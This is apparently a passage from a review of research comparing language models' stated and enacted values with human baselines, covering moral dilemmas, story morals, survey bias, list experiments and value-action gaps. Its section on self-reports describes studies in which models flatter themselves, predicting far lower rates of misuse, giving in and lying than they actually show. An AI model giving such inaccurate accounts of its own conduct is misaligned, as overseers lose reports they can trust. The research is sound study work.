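Russo and colleagues took their dilemmas from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Many of these posts are probably in the models' training data, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each one in neutral language. They kept only the 7.2% that it could no longer identify as coming from the forum, which left 1,618 dilemmas with an average of 32 human judgements each. Every model judged each dilemma as many times as people had, and gave a reason each time.

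A language model then extracted 3,783 expressions of values from all the reasons. Many were nearly identical, such as the emotional well-being of "Michael" and of "your brother", so a clustering program and five human annotators reduced them to 60 values.

Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but the models' mentions were more concentrated on a few values. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's, while well-being made up 10.9% and 2.2%.

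The 81.6% and 35.2% figures pool all the dilemmas, so the gap between them exaggerates how much narrower the models are on any one dilemma. People may use many values overall partly because they bring up different values in a dilemma about a wedding than in one about a debt. Russo and colleagues also calculated normalised entropy for each dilemma separately. This measure is 0 if every reason appeals to the same value and 1 if all values are equally common. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46, a much smaller gap.

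The models may also have mentioned more values in total. Russo and colleagues list the values that people mentioned more often than models did. The largest gap is for inclusivity, which people mentioned 41% more often. Yet values outside the models' top ten make up at least 64.8% of people's mentions and only 18.4% of the models', so people's share is about 3.5 times as large. If the 41% compares raw counts from equal numbers of reasons, both results can hold only if the models mentioned at least 2.5 times as many values as people did (3.5 / 1.41). In that case, the models mentioned the less common values nearly as often as people did, and added a great many mentions of autonomy and care.

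Style could explain some of this. The researchers asked the models to act as impartial moral evaluators and give concise explanations, whereas Reddit users were commenting on a stranger's quarrel. A reason stated outright, such as "she has a right to decide", is easier to label than a sarcastic remark or an anecdote about the commenter's sister.

The verdicts are better evidence because nobody had to extract a value from them. The models mostly agreed with the human judges when nearly all the judges agreed with each other. But when people were about evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. A model that always gave the same verdict would differ by 50. The models were much more one-sided than people on these dilemmas, where a user might benefit most from hearing more than one view.

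Models can express a wider range of values than they do by default. Russo and colleagues gave the models sets of values to reason from, drawn at random in proportion to how often people had raised them on similar topics. The average error in verdicts fell to 8 points, compared with 22 for the best other method, and the top ten values' share of mentions fell to 51.3%. The sets came from the same comments that served as the baseline, so the improvement might be smaller for a different population.

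All ten models date from early 2025 or earlier. They include OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Claude 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama 3 70B.

### The morals of stories

Wu and Piper translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages. Three people wrote a moral for each summary in each language. The researchers asked models to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country, and used the two best, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to study values.

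The same two models then labelled the Schwartz values in all the morals. Their labels agreed 85.3% of the time, but they had very different thresholds for assigning a value. GPT-4o found none of the ten values in 35.9% of the human morals and 2.6% of the model morals, while Gemini found none in 4.8% and 0.1%. Estimates of how often people draw lessons outside Schwartz's list therefore depend mainly on the labelling model.

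Both labellers found the same pattern of over- and under-represented values. This makes the pattern more credible, although both may be more likely to find values in polished, explicit prose like their own. One reader's moral was "Fate takes strange paths", which expresses no obvious value, whereas GPT-4o's morals for one story used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. Values that people rarely express, such as power and hedonism, were even rarer in the models' morals, while common ones such as benevolence were even more common.

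The human baseline may be slightly skewed. Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of the morals written by people because the morals closely resembled a model's, which could exclude people who happen to write like a model. Restoring those morals didn't change the conclusions about similarity.

The models' morals also varied less across languages than people's did, but the human data contained few cultural differences. On a measure of similarity in meaning, morals by people who spoke different languages scored 0.42, and morals by people who shared a language scored only 0.011 higher. Most of the variation that the models lacked was therefore between individuals.

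A final survey used readers' preferences as the baseline instead. Participants made over 2,100 choices between pairs of morals and, in every condition, preferred GPT-4o's to other people's. They also slightly preferred morals written by people from their own culture. A developer who scored models by readers' preferences would rate GPT-4o above a human writer, but one who wanted the full range of readers' interpretations would give it a lower score for the same morals.

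### Everyday decisions

Arunasalam and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in August and September 2024. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were already old then, and all six are now several generations behind current models. Each model completed every task 100 times. The models differed significantly from the crowdworkers in 166 of 180 comparisons.

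The differences between models and people varied in direction, so these results don't support a general claim that models are greener or more generous than people, or less so. In one task, the buyer could get a fruit basket from a farmers' market for $50 or from a chain store for $45. Claude always chose the market, 76% of people did, and the other five models each did so at most 5% of the time. People chose the greenest flight, which cost more, 28% of the time, Llama 3.1 and Claude chose it about half the time, and Llama 2 and Gemini never did. People tipped an average of 19.1% on a restaurant bill, while the models' averages ranged from 9.0% for GPT-3.5 to 18.9% for Gemini.

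A significant difference also needn't mean that a model disagrees with most people. In the privacy task, 70% of people paid extra for a battery from a shop that doesn't sell customers' data. Every model did so every time, and this consistency was enough to make the difference significant. With 100 answers on each side, a model that never varies will differ significantly from people if roughly ten or more of the people choose something else. The count of 21 tasks therefore includes both cases where models favoured a different option and cases where they favoured the same option as most people but varied less.

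Models and people disagreed more plainly on other tasks. When asked which language a Spanish speaker should learn next, 56% of people said English. The models never did, and mostly suggested Portuguese or French. This difference may reflect how the models understood the question more than their values, since a model might assume that an English-speaking user already knows English.

Changing the order of the options substantially changed all six models' choices in the tasks the researchers rechecked, but no order produced results like people's. Ordering also can't explain most of the findings, because 19 of the 30 tasks had no ordered options.

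The human data also have a weakness, because participants could say they would pay $5 more at a farmers' market without spending real money. They may have noticed, too, that the study concerned ethics. Their decisions are more concrete than questionnaire answers, but nearly as prone to social desirability bias.

### Findings that recur across baselines

Models' responses vary less than people's with every baseline. Zhang and colleagues examined 21 models closely, and 11 of them gave survey answers that varied less than those of any country's population. The models' moral reasons, verdicts, story morals and shopping choices were also more uniform than people's. Some of these results don't depend on value labels, so the labelling models can't have caused all of them.

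However, the comparison itself can make a model's answers look less varied than people's. In most of these tests, researchers ask one model the same question many times and compare its answers with those of many different people. One person who answered 100 times would also repeat themselves, so low variety isn't evidence that the model has narrower values than an individual person. It is still a reason not to use a model as a stand-in for a population, and it matters when millions of users get the same advice.

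When Russo and colleagues pooled the verdicts of their ten models, the average error fell only a little, evidently because the models had many of the same leanings. The pooled error was 0.22, compared with about 0.25 for the better single models.

How varied model answers seem compared with human ones also depends on what researchers measure. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), people and language models answered an open-ended question about how drone operators should handle their data. The typical model answer raised four themes and the typical human answer one, but the model answers were more similar to one another in wording and meaning than the human answers were.

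Findings about which values models favour are less consistent. Concern for others was prominent in the questionnaire answers, the moral reasons and the story morals. In the converted survey answers, stimulation ranked first for most closed models, most likely because of the doubtful labels. The finding that models favour benevolence is therefore more credible than the finding that they favour stimulation, but the task also affects which values appear. A request for a moral invites a general lesson about how to live, so a model that follows the request will rarely recommend pleasure or power.

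### One model and two records from the same people

These comparisons would be easier to interpret if researchers scored a model against two records from the same people. Huang and colleagues come closest to doing this. Their 47 participants completed the Portrait Values Questionnaire and then chose what to do in more than 100 situations adapted from Reddit posts. Each situation had four options, written by GPT-4o or Qwen 2.5 to express different Schwartz values. The ten models in the study also completed both tasks.

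The models' average profile correlated with people's at 0.91 on the questionnaire and 0.99 on the choices. By this measure, the models would score well against either people's questionnaire answers or their choices, even though people's average profiles on the two correlated at only 0.41.

The measure is lenient. It compares averages across ten values, so a model can score well by reproducing their usual order. Some options may also have been more sensible than others, regardless of the value they expressed. If the option written for power was often bad advice, people and models would both avoid it, which would raise the correlation even if they didn't agree about power.

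Averages also hide how much people differed. Two people's profiles could correlate at anything from −0.79 to 0.98, while any two models' choices correlated at 0.99 or more. Part of that contrast is noise, because people made far fewer choices. If a person picked a value in 10% of 107 choices, that percentage has a typical error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 107), or about 3 percentage points. Most of the models answered 75,000 times, so their error is much smaller. Models that agree almost perfectly on average can still make many different decisions, which may be why Arunasalam and colleagues found significant differences between models on 27 of their 30 tasks.

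None of these studies scores a model against both questionnaires and free writing from the same people. Yun and colleagues had both from 20 people, but they used the model to infer those people's values and didn't score the model's own.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give a model the same questionnaire and values essay as the 767 people in Boyd and colleagues' first study, and have the same readers label both sets of essays without knowing who wrote them. Because the essays ask writers to state their values, a full test would also need writing on another subject, such as advice to a friend in trouble. If the model then matched people's questionnaire answers but not their advice, the gap could no longer be due to comparing it with different people on each task.

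## What models say they value and what they do

A developer who trains a model to match people's survey answers usually hopes that its advice will fit people's values too, but it may not. Suppose a model ranks the environment above personal success on a questionnaire, as the New Zealand students did. When a student asks about the well-paid job at a polluting company, however, the model recommends it because of the salary. A test that scored only the questionnaire would miss this inconsistency.

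The *value–action gap* is the difference between the values a person or model states and the values their actions reflect. Training a model on survey answers doesn't automatically close this gap. In the fine-tuning experiment with Schwartz values, for example, training models to rate conformity low shifted their verdicts on quarrels slightly in the wrong direction.

### Socially desirable answers

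Personality tests provided early evidence that models' questionnaire answers can be biased. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a standard 100-item test and varied the number of items per prompt. GPT-4 described itself more favourably as it saw more items at once. When the number of items per prompt increased from one to 20, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change across the five traits was 1.20 human standard deviations.

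The models apparently recognised the test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify five random items as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey had about the same effect as showing it five items. A habit of agreeing with everything can't fully explain the change. If it did, reversing the wording of every item would have reversed the change, but this only reduced it by about half.

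When GPT-4 saw one item at a time, most of its scores were close to 3, the midpoint of the scale, so it may have been noncommittal rather than more honest. The experiment is good evidence that the answers depend on the testing situation, but much weaker evidence of a less pleasant personality behind them.

Newer models also lean towards socially desirable answers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, had 18 models play survey respondents with various backgrounds, using 406 questions, mostly from the World Values Survey and two long-running American surveys. All 18 leaned this way compared with real respondents, but only slightly, averaging 0.565 on a score where 0.5 means no lean. The real respondents probably flattered themselves somewhat too, so a score of 0.5 would mean only that a model exaggerates as much as people do.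 This measure is too different from the 2024 one, so we can't tell whether the problem has shrunk.

Li and colleagues trace the lean mainly to post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a helpful and harmless assistant. When they compared versions of Qwen 2.5 with and without this training, the post-trained version leaned further at four of five sizes. Letting models reason before they answered reduced the lean in all three models tested but didn't remove it. Three models told to play antisocial respondents, who were selfish and tolerant of harm, still didn't score below the human average on social desirability, concern for others or aversion to harm. A developer who used such models to simulate a population would underrepresent its antisocial members.

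### Indirect questions for models

Models that give approved answers to direct questions might answer indirect ones differently. Chupilkin tested this in *Hidden Topics* with a list experiment, which compares how many statements respondents endorse with and without a sensitive one on the list. The short list had two true statements (the Earth revolves around the Sun, dolphins are mammals) and two false ones (the Earth is flat, two plus two equals five). Each longer list added one sensitive statement, that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 each answered every version 100 times and reported only how many statements they agreed with.

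A longer list might by itself raise the number a model reports. To test this, Chupilkin added a fifth statement that was plainly false, that the Sun rises in the West. It had no effect on the count for any of the three models.

The statement on mass surveillance raised the count for all three models. The other three sensitive statements also raised it for Claude and Gemini. But neither model approved of those three when asked for a yes or no, and Claude didn't approve of surveillance either. Under both methods, GPT-5 approved only of surveillance.

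Chupilkin interprets the extra endorsements as hidden approval, but this list conceals little. Any model that knows basic facts will count two true statements on the short list, so an answer of three on the long list reveals that it agreed with the sensitive one. A list for people would use harmless statements on which they differ, so that the total wouldn't usually reveal a person's answer to the sensitive one. Concealment therefore doesn't explain why Claude's answers changed. Perhaps safety training discourages an explicit "yes" to torture more than an answer of three. Or perhaps, in a list of facts, the models took "can sometimes be justified" to mean that some people can make a case for it.

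The false statement doesn't test that second explanation, because it is clearly false. A harmless opinion with the same wording, such as "Working at weekends can sometimes be justified", would be a useful addition. If a model always agrees with that opinion when asked directly, adding it should raise the count by exactly one.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) also ran a list experiment, but about how models would behave rather than their opinions. Wherever direct questions had failed to predict a model's behaviour, the list experiment didn't reveal it either. They also tried randomized response, which worked for only one model on one test, and only because of how often that model chose the evasive answer. Chupilkin didn't compare his results with behaviour, so there is little evidence so far that indirect questions reveal the values a model acts on.

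In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin ran an endorsement experiment. He asked four models to score two mundane proposals from 0 to 100, one for a shared customs platform and one for reporting cyber incidents. He varied only the supporter named in the proposal. He ran each combination ten times, first asking for a number alone and then for a number with a short justification.

| Model | Format | US | EU | China | Russia |
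|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Number only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | With justification | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | Number only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet | With justification | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Number only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | With justification | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | Number only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
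| DeepSeek Chat | With justification | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Three of the models gave Chinese and Russian proposals lower scores whether or not they had to justify the score. DeepSeek did so only when it had to give reasons, while Gemini's penalties shrank when it had to give them. Asking for reasons therefore changed the judgement, and a developer who tested only one format would miss that DeepSeek's penalty depends on the format.

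The lower scores don't necessarily reflect dislike of either country. The models' justifications mention surveillance and data security, which are relevant to a cyber platform whoever is judging it, and Chupilkin accepts that some of these concerns may be legitimate. The experiment also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether the models are more suspicious than people are.

### Questionnaire answers compared with decisions

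The most direct way to find a value–action gap is to give a model a questionnaire about its values and then ask it to choose an action. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) did this in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* with ValueActionLens, a framework that includes 14,800 actions, each reflecting a value, across 12 cultures and 11 social topics. They found that models' stated values and chosen actions differed substantially, and that the size of the gap varied a good deal between situations and models.

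*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compares the values models state with the values in the advice they write. For each dilemma, a model first said which of the ten Schwartz values it would encourage, discourage or treat as neutral when advising the user. It then wrote the advice, and another model labelled the values in it. Four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48, where 1 is a perfect match and random labels get about 0.30. When they reasoned step by step before writing, the score fell slightly for three of them and rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash.

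Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which treats any value the advice doesn't mention as neutral. If a model says it would encourage six values and its short reply mentions three, the other three count as failures, even if nothing in the reply goes against them. Reasoning may lower the score by making replies more selective. GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice.

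*Knowing But Not Doing* reports similar correlations between questionnaire scores and choices for 47 people (0.41) and ten models (0.32). Huang and colleagues call the mismatch between scores and choices a "knowledge-action gap" shared by people and machines.

The correlations are low but very uncertain, because they compare average profiles across only ten values. With ten points, a correlation of 0.41 is compatible with anything from about −0.3 to 0.8, so the study can't show that models are less consistent than people, or even that the link is weak.

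The choices also measure values imperfectly. In one example, a mother is upset that her former partner plans to take their three-year-old son to his new girlfriend's house for a bouncy castle party. She can insist on being consulted about all such plans, propose a meeting to clarify their agreement, focus on how much fun the boy will have, or remind the father of family traditions. Most people would probably propose the meeting, whether they care most about pleasure, tradition or power. If many of the questions are like this, the choices mostly measure common sense, and they would correlate weakly with questionnaire answers even among people who always act on their values.

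In a second experiment, four models picked the action that matched a named value 88.7% of the time. When told to act as someone who holds the value, they picked that action slightly less often. The largest drop was 6.6 percentage points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. Huang and colleagues describe this as resistance to role-play. But an ambitious person doesn't choose the most ambitious option every time, so a small drop could also mean the models were playing the role realistically.

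This study also somewhat weakens the worry about survey matches. The models' average profile resembled people's on both tasks, so a developer who had checked only the questionnaire would have correctly guessed that the choices would be similar too.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues matched questions and decisions more closely in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (first posted in February 2026), which covers empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They turned items from psychological questionnaires into statements about giving advice, such as recommending that people who are upset with someone put themselves in that person's shoes. From each of 155 statements, they generated up to 16 dilemmas in which one action follows the statement and the other goes against it. They then asked 25 models how strongly they agreed with the statements and compared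 the answers with what the same models recommended in the dilemmas.

All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. For several traits, the more strongly a model agreed with a statement, the less often its recommendations followed that statement. The researchers warn against reading much into these negative trends, which they treat as a sign that self-reports don't predict advice, not as a stable tendency to recommend the opposite of what a model reports.

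This comparison used only dilemmas on which people were divided, to exclude cases where one answer was obviously right. This is sensible, but it makes the contradiction about impulsiveness less striking. Someone can believe that people should generally think before they act and still recommend acting quickly in a case where between 30% and 70% of people would do so.

The prompt also limited replies to two sentences and required the model to recommend exactly one action, because most models otherwise said both were possible. In another dilemma, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 told them to book, while everyone in the human sample preferred to wait. Without the restriction, a model could have suggested quickly checking their bank balance first.

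### Self-reports about assistants in general

Blandfort and Pawar tested self-reports against measured behaviour in nine evaluations. One measures, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one. Before seeing any questions, the model predicts how often it will give in. If its self-reports are accurate, it should predict higher rates for the subjects in which it gives in more often.

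Across 12 models, the average correlation between the rates a model predicted for itself and its actual rates was close to zero (0.04). Describing the situation as a conflict between the model's values raised it only to 0.09. Showing the model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well (0.28). The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better (0.35), and the best predictor was how other models had behaved (0.53).

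Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but very little knowledge of themselves in particular. Stronger models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were no better at describing themselves than smaller ones, though the data are also consistent with a small improvement.

Models gave more flattering answers when the question was about themselves. On tests where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On a test of misuse under pressure, their self-reports were 42 points below their actual rates. A model's statement that it wouldn't do something is therefore poor evidence of how it will act, while asking it about other AI systems produces answers that are at least as accurate and less biased.

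These tests measure conduct such as giving in, cheating and lying, so they don't directly measure how well a rating of benevolence predicts kind advice. But they suggest that a good survey score may mostly reflect a model's general idea of what a decent assistant would say. If so, two models could have the same score and behave quite differently.

### How answer options change the gap

Some of the measured gap comes from how researchers ask the questions. *Mind the Gap* compares 24 models' general priorities among 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, with their choices in 3,000 dilemmas about AI systems. In the usual design, a model has to pick one of two values and one of two actions. The study also let models answer that both are equal or that it depends, first only on the questions about values and then on the dilemmas as well. It ranked the values by how often each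 won, leaving out neutral answers.

In an invented example with three values, researchers ask a model about each pair ten times, varying the wording and order.

| Pair | When it must choose | When it may stay neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Protection or privacy | Protection 2, privacy 8 | Protection 2, privacy 0, "it depends" 8 |
| Protection or creativity | Protection 10 | Protection 10 |
| Privacy or creativity | Privacy 10 | Privacy 10 |

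When the model must choose, privacy wins 18 of its 20 comparisons (90%), protection wins 12 of 20 (60%) and creativity wins none. When the model may stay neutral, protection wins all 12 of its decided comparisons and privacy wins 10 of 12 (83%). Privacy's lead under forced choice came entirely from eight answers that the model gives only when it can't stay neutral.

Now suppose that in the dilemmas, where it has to act, the model favours protection, then privacy, then creativity. The rank correlation is:

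ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

With three values, n is 3. The forced answers reverse the dilemmas' order of protection and privacy, so the squared rank differences sum to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The answers with neutral options give the same order as the dilemmas, so ρ is 1. The apparent gap disappears even though the model made the same decisions.

The real results follow this pattern. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could stay neutral about values but still had to choose an action. When models could stay neutral in the dilemmas too, many of the correlations fell to around zero or below. Some models then gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma, so the few choices they made determined the whole ranking. If the model in the example chose an action in only 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas, and those choices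 happened to favour creativity, its correlation could be −1.

Neither correlation, 0.2 or 0.7, is therefore a fixed property of the model. The higher figure applies only to priorities that the model states firmly, because the method discards the rest. It fairly tests whether firm statements predict actions, but it overstates how much of a model's behaviour its statements predict. Which protocol is more realistic also depends on how the model is used. An AI agent that discovers a lie has to either report it or not, while a chatbot can usually tell a user that the right choice depends on the situation.

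The protocol can't explain every gap. Taubenfeld and colleagues let models choose the midpoint of a seven-point scale in their self-reports, then required a definite recommendation. The self-reports predicted the models' advice poorly, even though a similar combination produced the best agreement in *Mind the Gap*.

*Mind the Gap* also tests a remedy, which is to give each model its own ranking of the 16 values and instruct it always to follow the higher-ranked one. This rarely brought a model's choices closer to its ranking, and Claude models' choices moved further away. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had more success with instructions that named only the values relevant to a request, so a long list may be part of the problem.

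### Values in real conversations

All these tests use situations that researchers invented or adapted, but companies can also look at how their models behave with real users. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply involved judgement as well as facts. They had a Claude model list the values that each reply stated or implied. If a user complains that a job has changed, for example, advice to reshape the role implies that personal agency matters. Nobody read the sampled conversations, to protect users' privacy.

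The result was a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Other values varied by subject, with "healthy boundaries" coming up especially often in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude usually supported the values users expressed. It strongly resisted them in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when a request probably broke Anthropic's rules.

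This method avoids two problems with tests because the model isn't being tested and can answer as it likes. It also finds values that a questionnaire would miss. The World Values Survey has no question about how thorough advice should be, so a perfect match with its answers would be no evidence about some of the values Claude expressed most often.

But the frequencies depend on what people ask, just as the values in Reddit posts depend on the forum. The same model would express "healthy boundaries" more often in a week with more relationship questions. The labels also come from a model in the same family. Human reviewers judged them accurate 98.8% of the time, but accepting a suggested label is easier than arriving at it independently. A reply can also express transparency while leaving out something important, and readers could not detect the omission from the label.

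The study also can't show whether Claude shares its users' values, because it counted users' values only when they were stated explicitly but counted Claude's even when they were implied. To find a value–action gap, Anthropic would also need to give the same models a questionnaire and compare their answers with their replies to users on the same subjects.

### What a survey match can certify

A survey match can show that a model's answers resemble those of a known population on particular questions in a particular format. This is most of what users need from a program that only predicts poll results. Users of an adviser or agent mainly need to know how it will behave, and the match doesn't establish this because a developer can produce it without changing the model's behavior anywhere else.

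Li and colleagues' correction for the lean towards approved answers is a clear example. They ask the model each question twice, once as a respondent with a certain background and once as a respondent with no description. They then adjust the probability of each answer a:

corrected probability of a ∝ P(a | background) / P(a | no background)^α

The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the model gives the approved answer a probability of 70% with the background and 80% without it. With α at 0.5, the approved answer gets 0.70 / √0.80 = 0.78 and the other answer gets 0.30 / √0.20 = 0.67. After rescaling, the approved answer's probability is 54%. In one of the models tested, a correction of about this strength brought all six kinds of bias close to the human baseline.

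This is useful for simulating surveys, which is its proposed use. But the correction applies only to the answer options of each survey question. The model is unchanged, so it would give the student with the job offer the same advice as before. Fine-tuning on survey answers does change the model and can change its advice, but a developer can't tell from a better survey score whether the advice has changed too.

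A survey can still help a developer decide what to test. A priority that a model states firmly, in several wordings and even when it can stay neutral, is more likely to predict its choices than one it states only when forced. If the model's answers on the environment differ greatly from people's, its advice on the subject should be tested more closely. To certify that advice, the developer would have to collect it, for instance by varying the salary and the pollution in the student's question and comparing the model's recommendations with those people give in the same cases.

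## Arguments over which record should have authority

Nora handles orders for a small company. She rates honesty highest on a values questionnaire and tells her friends it matters most to her. But her messages are full of small lies. She blames the traffic when she has overslept, praises a friend's terrible singing, and tells customers that a late order has just left the warehouse when nobody has packed it. Now she asks an AI assistant to write to a customer about another late order.

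The developer of Nora's assistant has to decide which record better predicts what Nora would write and, separately, which record the assistant ought to follow. Her old messages are probably the better predictor, just as people's past lottery choices predicted their later ones slightly better than their instructions did. But even if the messages predicted Nora's next excuse perfectly, the developer would still have to decide whether the assistant should make it for her.

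In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) bases this separation on the distinction between facts and values. Studying what people do can't by itself tell us what we ought to do, because people may be mistaken. Gabriel says the same of what people already believe, so the argument doesn't automatically favour questionnaires. Nora's belief that honesty matters most is also just a fact about Nora. We need a further reason to give either record authority, such as that she is a good judge of how to live, or that she has a right to direct her own assistant.

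Researchers often leave that reason out. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute.

### Six things an assistant could follow

Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for alignment. For Nora's message, they could lead to quite different drafts.

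| Target | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Write exactly what she asks for, including an excuse |
| Expressed intentions | Work out what she means, perhaps that the customer should stay calm |
| Revealed preferences | Write an excuse, because she usually does |
| Informed preferences | Write what she would want if she reasoned well and knew how the customer would react |
| Interests | Write whatever is best for her, such as protecting her job |
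| Values | Do what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it |

Nora's messages are evidence of her revealed preferences, while her questionnaire is evidence of her values and, less directly, of what she would want if she were better informed. Neither record covers the customer's interests, which presumably include knowing where the order is.

Economists have often expected one ranking to serve several of these purposes. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces a 1977 passage in which the economist Amartya Sen objects that a single preference ordering has to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices. He calls anyone who has no use for these distinctions "a bit of a fool". If Sen is right, Nora's two records can disagree without either being wrong, because one describes what she thinks she should do and the other what she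 does.

### The case for stated values

People have desires about their own desires. Philosophers call Nora's desire to avoid an awkward conversation a first-order desire. She may also have a second-order desire not to give in to it. The standard example is an addict who takes a drug while wishing that the craving didn't move him. Someone who only watched him take it couldn't tell him apart from an addict who took the same drug without that wish.

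Suppose Nora's colleague Owen sends the same excuses and doesn't mind doing so. An assistant that learned only from their messages would treat the two of them the same way, although Nora might welcome help in being more honest and Owen would find it a nuisance. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. When these layers conflict, a person's choice shows which one prevailed, but asking them can reveal which one they think should have prevailed.

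People can also defend and revise what they say. If someone asks Nora whether honesty requires telling a friend that she sings badly, Nora may answer that she only meant honesty about things people rely on. Her answer makes the record of her stated values more accurate, and old messages alone can't provide this kind of clarification.

Rodemann and colleagues make a related argument using *transitivity*, the rule that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z. In experiments, people often break this rule even though they fully agree with it, especially when they have many options to compare. They mostly do so because they lose track, so an AI system that copied these violations would be copying mistakes. Rodemann and colleagues recommend a questioning method that prevents such contradictions. Once a person has ranked honesty above kindness and kindness above punctuality, the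 program infers that honesty ranks above punctuality and skips that question. The drawback is that the skipped question might have exposed a slip in one of the first two answers.

Transitivity is also a favourable case because the rule is precise and few people object to it. "Be honest" is much vaguer, and people who agree on it may still disagree about what it requires.

Rodemann and colleagues support their position with an experiment on writing quality, in which an old language model, GPT-2 XL, produced text by two methods. Text from the first method was statistically closer to human writing (87 against 83 out of 100). Text from the second scored higher on a formula that rewards coherence and variety (90 against 82), and human judges chose it as the more coherent 66% of the time. Rodemann and colleagues treat the judges' preference for the text less like human writing as evidence for principles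 over observed behaviour. That preference is at least as much evidence for asking people, since the judges' opinions decided which text was better.

A developer who attributes the gap between Nora's answers and her messages to social desirability bias, and lowers her honesty score, is making a mistake if Nora is sincere. She may hold the standard she reports but fail to meet it, whereas someone giving a biased answer claims a standard they don't hold. The gap looks the same in both cases. Indirect questions could help to separate them, and answers to such questions suggest only modest distortion on most topics, but they can't detect self-deception.

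The most serious objection to stated values is that people give nothing up by stating them, and that they don't settle what to do in hard cases. "Honesty matters most" doesn't tell the assistant what to do when the truth would humiliate a friend or get the user fired. The user may also have ticked the top box in three seconds, since a questionnaire lets her report a considered view but doesn't ensure that she has one. Kanwal and Tran add that asking a question partly creates the answer. For instance, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the probabilities are identical.

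One reply is that the assistant should follow what Nora would endorse after long and careful reflection. No record of this exists, so a developer would have to predict what she would endorse. The prediction would depend on how the developer imagined the reflection, including how long it lasted, what Nora learned and whom she talked to. A poorly designed process could subject her to new social pressures or leave her with values she would now find repugnant.

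### The case for what people write and do

Nora's messages show how she handles conflicts between values. She invents reasons for being late and flatters her friends, but she has never misled a customer about a price or a safety fault. She seems to put kindness and convenience above honesty in small matters, but honesty first when somebody could get hurt or lose money. An assistant can learn much more from this than from a top rating for honesty. The messages also reveal concerns that no questionnaire covered. For example, in some messages she hides the reason for a delay to protect a trainee who forgot the order.

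Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain why such detail matters. Philosophers call honesty a *thick* concept because it both describes and judges conduct. To act on Nora's wish to be honest, an assistant has to know what counts as honest, but a preference, in the economist's sense, is only a ranking of one option above another.

The paper models a decision in three stages. Nora first judges a draft separately for honesty, kindness and anything else she cares about. She then weighs these judgements against each other, if she can, and finally chooses. Sometimes the second stage fails because the options are good in such different ways that neither is better overall. An observer sees only the final choice. Seeing many choices in varied situations can help the observer reconstruct the earlier stages, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that choices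 alone may not contain enough information about the values behind them.

But choices also have causes other than values. Nora may have a manager who punishes anyone who admits to a delay. She may have pasted the same sentence into emails for years without thinking about it, or she may give in to temptation late on a Friday. An assistant that learned from her messages could therefore mistake the effects of constraint, habit or weakness for what she cares about, and then repeat them automatically.

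Suppose people send a customer an excuse whenever their wish to keep the customer calm and their fear of the manager together outweigh their concern for honesty. This kind of choice alone would reveal little about the strength of each motive.

- **Nora:** calm 3, fear 6, honesty 8. She sends the excuse, because 9 is more than 8.
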